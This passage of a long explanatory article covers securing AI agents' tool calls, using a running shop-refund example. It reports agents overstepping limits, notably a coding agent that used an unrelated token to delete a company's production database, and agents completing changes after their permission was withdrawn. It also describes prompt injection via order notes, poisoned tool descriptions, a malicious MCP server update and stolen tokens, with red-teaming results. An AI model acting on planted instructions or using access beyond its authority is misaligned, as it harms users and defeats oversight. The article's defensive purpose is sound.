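| RefundTools to the payment API | `https://api.pay.example` | RefundTools |

A thief who steals the harness's token can now use it only to send requests to RefundTools, which still applies its limits. The payment API would reject the token because its audience is RefundTools.

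RefundTools is now an OAuth client of the payment company as well as a server for the shop, so the employee logs in twice, once for each token. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers, and 81 of them got access to another service this way.

The arrangement can turn RefundTools into a confused deputy. Model Context Protocol describes an attack that needs four conditions. For it to work, RefundTools must use a single client ID with the payment company for all its customers, allow dynamic registration, and have no consent page of its own. The payment company's login server must also store a cookie after the first approval and not ask again.

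The attacker registers a program with RefundTools and sends the employee a link. The link opens the payment company's login page in the employee's browser. The payment company detects the cookie, skips the consent page and sends a code to RefundTools. RefundTools then sends a code of its own to the attacker's callback address. The attacker can now use RefundTools as the employee, who was never asked to approve this access.

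To prevent this, RefundTools must show its own consent page before forwarding anyone to the payment company. The page must name the program, the permissions it requests and its callback address, and RefundTools must store approvals separately for each program.

Two logins also give developers more chances to make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found seven servers that stored the client's callback address in the `state` value of the third-party login without protecting it against changes. On one, a database management server, an attacker could edit the address and take over a user's account. Keeping the address on the server and sending only a random reference to it would have prevented this.

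MCP requires a separate token for the payment API but does not specify how that token should identify the shop's agent or employee 417. The payment company may therefore see only that the request came from RefundTools. Token exchange could pass along the identities of the agent and the employee if both companies supported it. RefundTools also has to store payment tokens for all its customers, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

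### Letting the company approve access

Asking each user for consent suits people who control their own data. In a company, it means every new employee has to approve each service separately, and when someone leaves, an administrator has to find and cancel those approvals. An employee might also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

An optional extension, which Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes, gives the decision to the company's login server. For the refund, it works like this:

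1. The employee logs in to the harness through the shop's login server, and the harness keeps the resulting proof of identity, called an ID token.
2. The harness asks the shop's login server to exchange the ID token for a signed statement addressed to the payment company's login server. This statement is called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant).
3. The shop's login server checks its own rules, such as whether support staff may use the payment service. If they may not, the process stops here.
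4. The harness sends the ID-JAG to the payment company's login server, which checks the signature, matches the employee to an account and issues an access token.

The employee never sees the payment company's consent page. The payment company still learns which employee is involved, because the ID-JAG contains a stable identifier for that person. The payment company has to trust the shop's login server, and the two companies must arrange this trust beforehand.

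Revocation takes effect immediately for new tokens, because the shop's login server can refuse the next request. A token that the payment company has already issued would normally keep working until it expires, although the extension's documentation describes revocation as immediate across all clients.

According to Model Context Protocol, the extension is now stable, and Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also support it, as do servers from Asana, Atlassian, Figma and several others. None of the servers Model Context Protocol lists is from a payment company.

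### How many servers check who is calling?

Authorisation is optional in MCP. A server can follow the specification and still accept calls from anyone who finds its address.

The OAuth procedure also doesn't apply to local servers, which the harness starts on its own machine and communicates with through standard input and output. Under the specification, these servers should take credentials from their environment, the settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts. The credential is often a long-lived API key, which has all the weaknesses of a key shared within a company.

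Zhou and colleagues made the best available count of public servers. They searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines, contacted 28,715 candidates, and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers:

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers examined seemed to be tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. One was a company's internal customer database, open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The catalogues miss servers behind firewalls and on private networks, so the count is weak evidence about servers inside companies.

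Bloomberry (2026) got a similar result by looking for servers at addresses such as `mcp.yourcompany.com`, which suggest an official company product. It found that 38.7% of these servers required no authentication.

In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) had a language model read the README files of 5,205 MCP server projects on GitHub, and about 8.5% appeared to use OAuth credentials. This figure is often quoted as the rate of OAuth adoption, but Skverer was mainly interested in how the servers get access to other services and did not test whether a running server checks its callers. The model failed to identify the credential type for 26.4% of the projects.

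A server can use OAuth and still have it set up badly. All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail had at least one flaw. That sample is probably worse than average, because it included only servers with dynamic registration and left out 316 that the researchers couldn't test because of strict company access controls. Ordinary websites also do poorly. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 test by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

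The tests also predate the July version of MCP, and I found no later measurement of whether its stricter rules have changed what developers do.

### What MCP leaves to the payment company

MCP specifies how the harness finds the login server and obtains a token, and what the MCP server must check when it receives the token. It doesn't cover how the login server works internally, so the payment company decides how employees prove who they are and how long tokens last. MCP recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't set a specific lifetime.

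The access tokens that agents use are normally bearer tokens. The Model Context Protocol roadmap from August includes finishing support for DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which would bind each token to a private key in the harness.

The payment company also decides what its scopes mean. Like `orders.read` in the shop's own database, `refunds:create` isn't limited to a particular order. It also doesn't limit the amount, so the agent could use the same token to refund 6,000 euros unless the payment company or the shop adds a check.

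## What decides whether a particular call may go ahead?

The scope `refunds:create` covers any order and any amount, so some program has to check each call against the shop's rules before the refund goes through.

### A policy for one refund

The rules can be short. This Python function checks the order, the amount, the employee who asked and the number of refunds that employee has already made that day:

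```python
LIMIT_EUR = {"junior": 50, "senior": 200}   # per refund
MAX_PER_DAY = 20                            # refunds per employee

def check_refund(call, employee, open_order, refunds_today):
    if call.order_id != open_order.id:
        return "deny: not the order the employee opened"
    left = open_order.paid_eur - open_order.refunded_eur
    if not 0 < call.amount_eur <= left:
        return "deny: amount does not fit the order"
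    if call.amount_eur > LIMIT_EUR[employee.role]:
        return "deny: above the employee's limit"
    if refunds_today >= MAX_PER_DAY:
        return "deny: too many refunds today"
    return "allow"
```

Suppose employee 417 is a senior, has made three refunds today and has opened order A-1042, for which the customer paid 60 euros. The agent proposes a 60-euro refund on that order. The proposed call passes all four checks, so the harness sends it.

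The agent then reads a note on the order containing an instruction to refund 45 euros on order A-1077 as well, and proposes that refund. The token is still valid and the amount is smaller than the one the harness just allowed. But the employee never opened A-1077, so the function returns a denial without having to recognise the note as an attack.

Only `call` comes from the model. The harness gets the employee's role from the login, the order from the database and the count from the record of completed refunds. If the model supplied the role, a planted note could lead it to give a junior employee a higher one. Surapani and colleagues similarly warn about rules that depend on facts produced by the model those rules are supposed to govern.

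The order check will also block some legitimate requests. An employee might type "refund both of this customer's orders" with only one of them open. The shop could have a model turn each request into a list of permitted orders, but anyone who can manipulate the model could then add orders to the list. Asking the employee to confirm the list reduces that risk but gives them one more thing to read.

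### Where to put the check

The shop could place its rules in the model's instructions, in the harness, in the payment service, or in a gateway, which is a program that relays requests to outside services.

| Place | What the check can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions or training | The whole conversation | The model may ignore the rule, and then nothing stops the call |
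| The harness | The call, the employee and the origin of each piece of text | Calls that a sub-agent or script sends by another route |
| A gateway | The tool, the arguments and the token | The conversation, so it cannot tell a requested refund from a planted one |
| The payment service | Every refund request, whatever its route | The shop's staff limits and usually the employee |

A check close to the model has more information about the task than a check close to the service, but less power to stop a call. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant asked to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A gateway at the email service would receive a valid token and an outside recipient, so it would have to block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the harness can refuse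 the call because the user asked only for a summary and the address came from an invitation. But if a sub-agent calls the email service directly, only the email service can stop the call.

Training a model to prioritize its user's instructions over text it finds elsewhere reduces the number of bad calls it proposes. Surapani and colleagues still reject it as the only control, because it doesn't always work and leaves no record of a decision. They recommend several layers of control. The shop could reasonably run the refund policy in the harness and keep the payment token in a gateway that accepts requests only from the harness. A script that bypassed the harness would then have no credential to use.

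Some harm comes from a sequence of calls. Reading the customer list and emailing a supplier may each be fine, but an agent that has read the list could email it to the supplier. Only a check with access to the earlier calls can refuse the email.

### Many small permitted calls

The refund policy lets one senior employee's agent pay out 20 refunds of 200 euros a day, 4,000 euros in total, without any call being refused. A limit on the day's total would reduce this. The shop would also need a limit across all staff, or an attacker could spread refunds over several employees' agents. The system has to check the count and increase it in a single step. Otherwise two agents working for the same employee can both read "19 refunds today" and both pay.

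Money is the easy case because euros add up. Surapani and colleagues are concerned with information. An assistant with permission to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of the four sources discloses. No single read breaks a rule, and it is hard to say what the running total would even be. They call limits of this kind aggregation bounds and make them one of seven requirements for authorising agents. They then rate how far existing products meet each requirement:

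| Requirement | Meaning for the refund | MCP with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | A verified chain links the payment to employee 417 | Partial | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | The permission names the order, amount and time limit | Substantial | Partial |
| Narrowing | A sub-agent never gets more access than the agent that called it | None | None |
| Aggregation bounds | Permitted reads cannot add up to knowledge outside the task | None | None |
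| Temporal validity | Permission ends when the task does | Substantial | Substantial |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent program can block the call | Substantial | Substantial |
| Audit | A tamper-resistant record leads back to a person | Partial | Substantial |

Bedrock Agents is Amazon's hosted service for running agents. A third, illustrative arrangement, in which an agent at one company hands work to an agent at another, scored "none" on all seven.

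The ratings are based on documentation, not on test attacks against the products. "Substantial" looks generous for MCP's runtime enforcement. The MCP server checks the token and scope on each request, but MCP includes no policy on arguments, so a 6,000-euro refund would pass. The finding on aggregation is firmer because Surapani and colleagues also compared ten families of security mechanism against the seven requirements, and aggregation bounds were the only requirement that no family met more than partially.

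The shop needn't wait until all seven problems are solved. For one agent with a fixed set of tools inside one company, Surapani and colleagues consider identity and runtime enforcement essential, audit important, and the rest less urgent.

### When permission ends before the call takes effect

A check may be out of date by the time the call runs. In the few seconds between a check and a payment, a manager could withdraw approval or a colleague could refund the same order. Programmers have long known this as the gap between time of check and time of use. Agents tend to widen it because they read other material, wait for approvals and hand work to sub-agents before they act.

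Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues that a change is authorised only if permission for that exact change is still valid when it takes effect. One test used LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, with a service that stores support tickets. Five models worked through ticket tasks: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A script played the approver and the ticket's owner, and after giving approval it sometimes withdrew it or changed the ticket. The ticket service rechecked the approval in the same indivisible database step that made the change.

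The agents attempted 131 writes. The service applied all 62 that had a current approval for that exact change and refused the other 69. A correctly built check should produce this split, so the comparison without the check is more informative. In 23 runs where the ticket changed before the approval arrived, LangChain's standard approval step let through all 28 writes, none of which still had valid permission. It displayed the ticket when the model requested the write, then accepted the later approval without checking the ticket again. The model had no turn in between, so even a perfect model could not have caught the change.

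The same fault appeared without any staged interference. All five models sent two writes to one ticket in a single message, and both writes were approved against version 7. The first write created version 8, which made the second approval out of date, but LangChain carried out the second write anyway.

In a separate study, Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents behave better when they can find out about a change. Each model had 36 runs per condition in which permission or the facts behind it changed partway through. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task through an unauthorised change:

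| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused some of the tasks under its cybersecurity rules. The "no signal" column is a little unfair to all five models, since their tools could not reveal a withdrawn approval. The status tool could reveal one, but only GPT used it consistently. Telling the agent about a change therefore helps a lot, while relying on it to check mostly doesn't. A notice can't help if the change comes after the agent last looks.

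Ordinary test scores don't show whether an agent still had permission to act. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and withdrew permission just before the first change to the database. Four of the five models went on to complete the task without authority in every unprotected run, and the benchmark's official scorer gave those runs full marks.

The refund is harder to protect than a support ticket because the approval is in the shop's systems and the money is in another company's. Checking again just before sending the request catches approvals that have already been withdrawn, but misses those withdrawn a moment later. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which authorizes one exact change, works once and expires quickly. The approval service does not issue a reservation after the approval is withdrawn, and the service making the change cannot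 proceed without one.

An issued voucher stays valid until it expires, so a short lifetime is safer but causes more writes to fail. With vouchers lasting 100 milliseconds, almost no writes finished in time on a desktop computer running sixteen workers in one program. On cloud machines with a separate program for each worker, more than 95% of writes finished in time when the workers were changing different records. The check, voucher and write together typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, too short a delay for someone waiting for a refund to notice.

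Strict checks also block harmless work. Santos-Grueiro's policy tied each approval to the entire ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read led to 16 refusals across the five models. The tasks were synthetic and the withdrawals were scripted, so these figures don't measure how often permission lapses in real deployments.

The shop could use the voucher scheme only if the payment company accepted vouchers. Otherwise, the shop can still record the refund as pending in the same database step as its own check. This stops a second agent from refunding the order, though it leaves a short gap in which a manager's change of mind comes too late.

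### Asking a person

A policy can return "ask" as well as "allow" or "deny". For example, it can send refunds above the employee's limit to a manager. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh human approval for payments, deletions, permission changes, software deployments and messages to outsiders. A shop that followed this literally would need two approvals per refund, one for the payment and one for the email to the customer. An employee handling 20 refunds a day would get 40 prompts and would probably soon stop reading them.

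Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that too many prompts lead to automatic clicking, while with too few, the prompt may arrive only after an irreversible step. They don't measure where the right balance lies and treat it as an open research question. In the shop, the employee has already asked for a 60-euro refund on order A-1042, so asking them to confirm the same refund adds little. A prompt is more useful when the call differs from the request, for example by refunding 600 euros or a second order.

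The prompt "Allow this action?" doesn't tell the employee what they would be authorizing. A better prompt would state that the call would refund 45 euros on A-1077, that the employee opened A-1042, and that the idea for the refund came from a customer's note. The employee could then approve the call once, edit it or refuse it.

The harness also has to send exactly what the person approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories in which an agent product did something its approval did not cover. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did more than the approval named or displayed. For example, the coding tool Cursor showed a command but hid its arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is elsewhere. One remedy is to store a fingerprint of the approved arguments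 and refuse any call that doesn't match it. OpenAI's kit for building agents already looks up approvals by such a fingerprint.

### Hints from the tool server

An MCP server can attach hints that mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or idempotent (repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect). A harness might use these hints to decide when to involve a person, for instance by letting every read-only tool run without asking.

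The server's operator writes the hints, and a dishonest operator can mark a tool that deletes orders as read-only. A false idempotent hint could lead a harness to repeat a refund after a timeout and pay twice. MCP's specification therefore tells clients not to trust hints from untrusted servers. A harness can safely add a check because of a hint, since a false "destructive" label causes only an unnecessary prompt. It shouldn't drop a check because an unfamiliar server labels its tool harmless.

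Tool descriptions can also be misleading when nobody intends to deceive. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool's behaviour may drift from its description as programmers change the code, and that many descriptions leave out side effects. They want companies to establish what a tool does from its code and recorded behaviour, and to tie the approval to a particular version. A shop that connects to another company's server usually can't read the code, but it can keep its own list of tools and risk levels, and block any tool whose description has changed until someone has reviewed the change.

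### When the check itself is down

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a policy check for robots that take their plans from a language model. An operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and time. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compares each proposed action with the mission. In the paper's example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera captures a printed notice that redirects deliveries to Station 103. The route to 103 is physically safe, but the program blocks it because the signed destination is 101.

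AuthGuard-R fails closed. It rejects an action if the signature is invalid, a field is missing, its information about the robot is out of date, or the checking program hits an error. The robot's controller must also not fall back on the model's raw plan when the checking program crashes.

Refund software needs the same two rules. If an employee's role is missing from `LIMIT_EUR`, the Python function above raises an error instead of returning an answer. The harness must treat that error as a denial. If the code logs the error and continues, the system fails open, perhaps without the programmer noticing.

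Refusing every action can be dangerous when the agent is a robot, so Chepuri and Srivastava allow a few emergency actions authorised in advance. The robot may stop moving, release a dangerous grip, return to a marked safe position or call for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each. The nearest equivalents for the refund agent are to save the request in a queue, alert a person and tell the employee that no money has moved.

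The AuthGuard-R experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, both well behind the best current models. In 240 attack trials, the models proposed 109 actions outside the mission, and AuthGuard-R refused all of them. The trials tested hostile instructions but not an outage, so the case for failing closed rests on the design argument. An early run also showed that a policy check can enforce only the conditions written into the policy. AuthGuard-R let a robot return to base without good reason because the signed policy did not require its battery to be low. The refund function has a similar gap because it has no rule about which account receives the money.

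The objection to failing closed is that outages also harm people. Customers wait for money the shop owes them, and staff under pressure may issue refunds by hand on the payment company's website, where the shop's policy doesn't apply. If the check is often down, people learn to work around it. An attacker may also be able to cause an outage without breaking the check. Surapani and colleagues note that a flood of borderline calls could use up the capacity of a slow policy check.

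The shop can run a second copy of the checker and decide in advance how much loss to accept during an outage. It might let the harness make up to ten refunds a day of at most 20 euros each while the checker is down, and queue the rest. The harness would have to keep that count itself. The shop could then lose at most 200 euros a day, even if an attacker caused the outage. For small refunds, this seems better than refusing them all. It would be a bad choice for actions whose damage can't be capped this way, such as deleting a database.

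### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

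The agent searched for an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and the volume and its backups were gone within nine seconds. Crane's setup included written instructions against irreversible commands that the user had not requested, but they had no effect because nothing outside the model enforced them.

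Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main facts but differs on the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope, the whole account, although Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but a deletion made through the API took effect immediately.

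When Crane wrote, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings were missing. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

Railway would have refused the deletion if the token had been limited to domain operations. Railway's narrower tokens might not have prevented it. Abdelwahab describes the workspace and project tokens as covering part of an account and doesn't mention limits on particular operations, so a token for the live project could perhaps still have deleted its volume. A check in Cursor's harness would have had to recognise a deletion inside a general-purpose web command. Railway's MCP server offers only a fixed set of tools, but the agent called the API directly. Checking the permission again at the moment of deletion would not have helped, since nobody had withdrawn it.

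The database could be reached only through Railway's own systems, and Railway has since made its API hold all deletions for 48 hours. That delay would not have blocked the agent's request, but Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, which would have left almost two days to cancel the deletion.

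## How can attackers misuse an agent's access to tools?

Nobody attacked PocketOS, but an attacker could have done the same damage with the same token. Attackers can misuse an agent's tools in four main ways. They can plant instructions in text the agent reads, publish a tool with a misleading description, change a tool server after a company has approved it, or steal the agent's credentials. Planted text and misleading descriptions work by influencing the model, but an altered server or stolen credentials can cause harm even if the model behaves perfectly.

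### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Return to the customer's note that led the agent to propose a 45-euro refund on order A-1077. Suppose this time that the harness has no refund policy and sends the call. The payment service checks it:

| Check | Result for the planted refund |
|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and still valid? | Yes, the payment company issued it minutes ago |
| Was it issued for this service? | Yes |
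| Did the shop's agent send the request? | Yes |
| Does the scope cover refunds? | Yes |

All four answers are correct. Authentication catches impostors, and there is no impostor here. The customer never logged in or touched the token.

Surapani and colleagues explain this by separating two trails. One shows how authority passes from the employee to the agent to the payment service, and the other shows where each piece of text came from. Authentication covers only the first, and prompt injection enters through the second. The order database is on both trails because the agent needs permission to read it and it supplies text written by strangers.

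The shop's refund policy would have blocked this call, but planted text can also cause a wrong refund that the policy allows. If the employee types "refund whatever this customer is owed" and the note falsely claims that everything arrived broken, the agent may refund 60 euros when the shop owed 20. The policy wouldn't block this refund because it is for the right order and an allowed amount. A human clerk might believe the same lie, so this is partly ordinary fraud.

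### How often planted instructions work

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early set of tests on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent comes across text planted by an attacker while doing an ordinary task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model and tried them on tasks they had not used during development. The best one succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

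Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. The model is now two years old, so these figures don't describe current models, but they still show that a good score against old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They successfully attacked every model at least once. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. A shop that uses a weaker model to save money is therefore exposed to attacks developed against more resistant ones.

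Newer models resist known attacks far better. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks taken from such contests. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. The fifteen-attempt rate was 0.0% for tool use, the category closest to the refund agent. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

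However, these attacks were not written for Fable 5.1. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make its score worse. New attacks can also worsen an older model's score. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% after fifteen attempts in July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It scored 4.8% in the September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

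Anthropic also reports a harsher test, in which Gray Swan trains an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The attacker then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Probes, in the table, are filters that inspect tool results for planted instructions:

| Model, with thinking on | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
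|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark but clearly worse here. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the exact setup and could be caught if they tried 200 times. That is fair, but a customer could place quite a few small orders with different notes before anyone at the shop became suspicious.

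OpenAI's results, from different tests, also show that planted text is harder to defend against than direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's standing instructions. In August 2026, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate was 3.77% for instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool results, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

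### Text that an employee pastes in

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that this weakness involves text that staff paste into the chat. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also lists pasted text among the behaviour changes that developers should plan for.

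In a shop's customer support, an employee may well copy a customer's email into the chat and type "please sort this out". The customer's words then become part of the employee's message, which the model should obey, and the harness can't separate them from the employee's own words. The shop could add a separate box for pasted material, or have the agent fetch the email with a tool, so that the harness can label the text as coming from a customer.

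### Misleading tool descriptions

The model also reads tool descriptions, and a dishonest server operator can use them to plant instructions about other tools.

Suppose the shop connects a free parcel-tracking server whose description includes a false rule that order emails must also go to a "compliance" address. When the employee asks for a refund, the agent issues it correctly, then sends the confirmation to the attacker as well as the customer. The agent never calls the tracking tool, so a record of its calls lists only tools that the shop trusts.

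*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such descriptions work. Its 1,348 test cases were built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and each paired a harmless request with one added tool that had a malicious description. An attack counted as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. The average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and was 70.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Models almost never refused outright, and the highest refusal rate, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was under 3%.

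Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, which they attributed to those models following instructions better. The contest described by CAISI showed no consistent link between capability and robustness. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks taken from tests of planted tool results almost never worked when placed in tool descriptions. A model's score on one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other.

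*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reports much milder results than MCPTox. Five agent setups, using Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini models, each resisted nine or ten out of ten misleading tool descriptions. They resisted seven or eight out of ten attacks in which a tool result contained an instruction to send data to an outside address. Ten cases per attack are too few to overturn MCPTox's findings, but MCPTox tested models that are now old, so its figures shouldn't be taken as the risk with current models.

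Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Few companies can investigate who made more than a handful of them. The simplest protection is for the harness to offer the model only the tools a task needs, since the model can't follow instructions in a tool description it never receives. An agent issuing a refund, for example, doesn't need a parcel tracker.

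### A server that turns malicious after approval

Blocking tools whose descriptions have changed doesn't help if the operator of an approved server changes only the code.

In September 2025, an impostor used `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server for sending email, to copy users' messages. The impostor had published the package under the name of Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, and built up trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address that the impostor controlled. Postmark wrote in a public notice that it had nothing to do with the package. Koi Security, the security company that discovered the change, put downloads at about 1,500 a week.

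If the shop's agent had used this server, the attacker would have received every refund confirmation, including the customer's name and order. The agent would have made a correct call and received an accurate reply that the email had been sent. Resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because the model had no malicious text to read. A firewall that allowed traffic only to Postmark would not have stopped the leak either, because the extra copy was sent through Postmark's real service.

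A shop that had reviewed version 1.0.15 and blocked automatic updates would have kept the harmless code. Blocking updates also delays security fixes until the shop reviews them. If the server runs on another company's computers, the shop can't control which version runs, so it has to rely on the operator and limit what the server's credentials permit.

### Stolen credentials

An attacker who steals a working token can call the service directly, without going through the agent. Model Context Protocol warns that these requests look legitimate to the service.

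The largest documented case involves Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites owned by the software firm Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's August 2025 report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many of those accounts between 8 and 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google later said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

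Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of them. It reported that the attacker copied the text of customer support cases, in which Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens. Cloudflare replaced them all and told customers to treat any password or key they had sent to its support team as compromised. An attacker can gain more from a support agent's read access than from its power to issue refunds, because people put secrets in support messages.

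The attacker stole Drift's tokens without tricking its model. Salesloft's investigation found that the attacker had been in Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept source code, between March and June, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Audience checks did not help, since the attacker used each token at the service it was meant for. Binding the tokens to private keys might not have helped either if Drift had stored the keys in the same place. The attacker also tried a stolen token on the Salesforce account of Okta, an identity company, but failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

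Shorter token lifetimes reduce the damage only if the thief doesn't also get the refresh token. For desktop programs and other clients that cannot keep a secret, the Model Context Protocol requires login servers to replace the refresh token every time it is used. If a thief and the real program both try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect the reuse and cancel access.

### Training and filtering

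Some defences against planted text make the model less likely to obey it, and others limit what happens if it does. Training models to put their users' instructions first seems to work, judging by the falling rates in the 2026 system cards. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar improvement in a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which a shop might choose for routine support.

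Filters inspect text before the model acts on it. In Anthropic's coding test, they cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. How much a filter helps depends heavily on its quality. In an older test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no filter, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

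A detector that flags too much also blocks legitimate work. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a detector on an agent running GPT-4o. It cut successful attacks from about 58% to 8%, but even when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 69% to 41%. A support agent is especially prone to this problem because customers' messages are full of requests. A detector could flag "Please cancel my order and refund me" as an instruction in untrusted text, although the employee needs to see that request.

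Published results have overstated how well such defences work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested. Anthropic cites this work as its reason for using attackers that adapt.

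### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes obey planted text and design the software so that this does little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six such designs. All six require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with serious consequences.

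The most restrictive pattern lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. A less restrictive one makes the model commit to a list of calls before it reads anything, so planted text can change an email's contents but cannot add a refund. Another removes unneeded text from the model's input. The shop would lose almost nothing by doing this, because the agent needs only the amount, the payment status and the customer's address to issue a refund. The harness can therefore delete the customer's note from the order record before passing it on.

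CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, allows more complicated tasks. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. For a refund with a personal reply, it might look like this:

```python
order = read_order("A-1042")
complaint = extract("What went wrong?", order.note)
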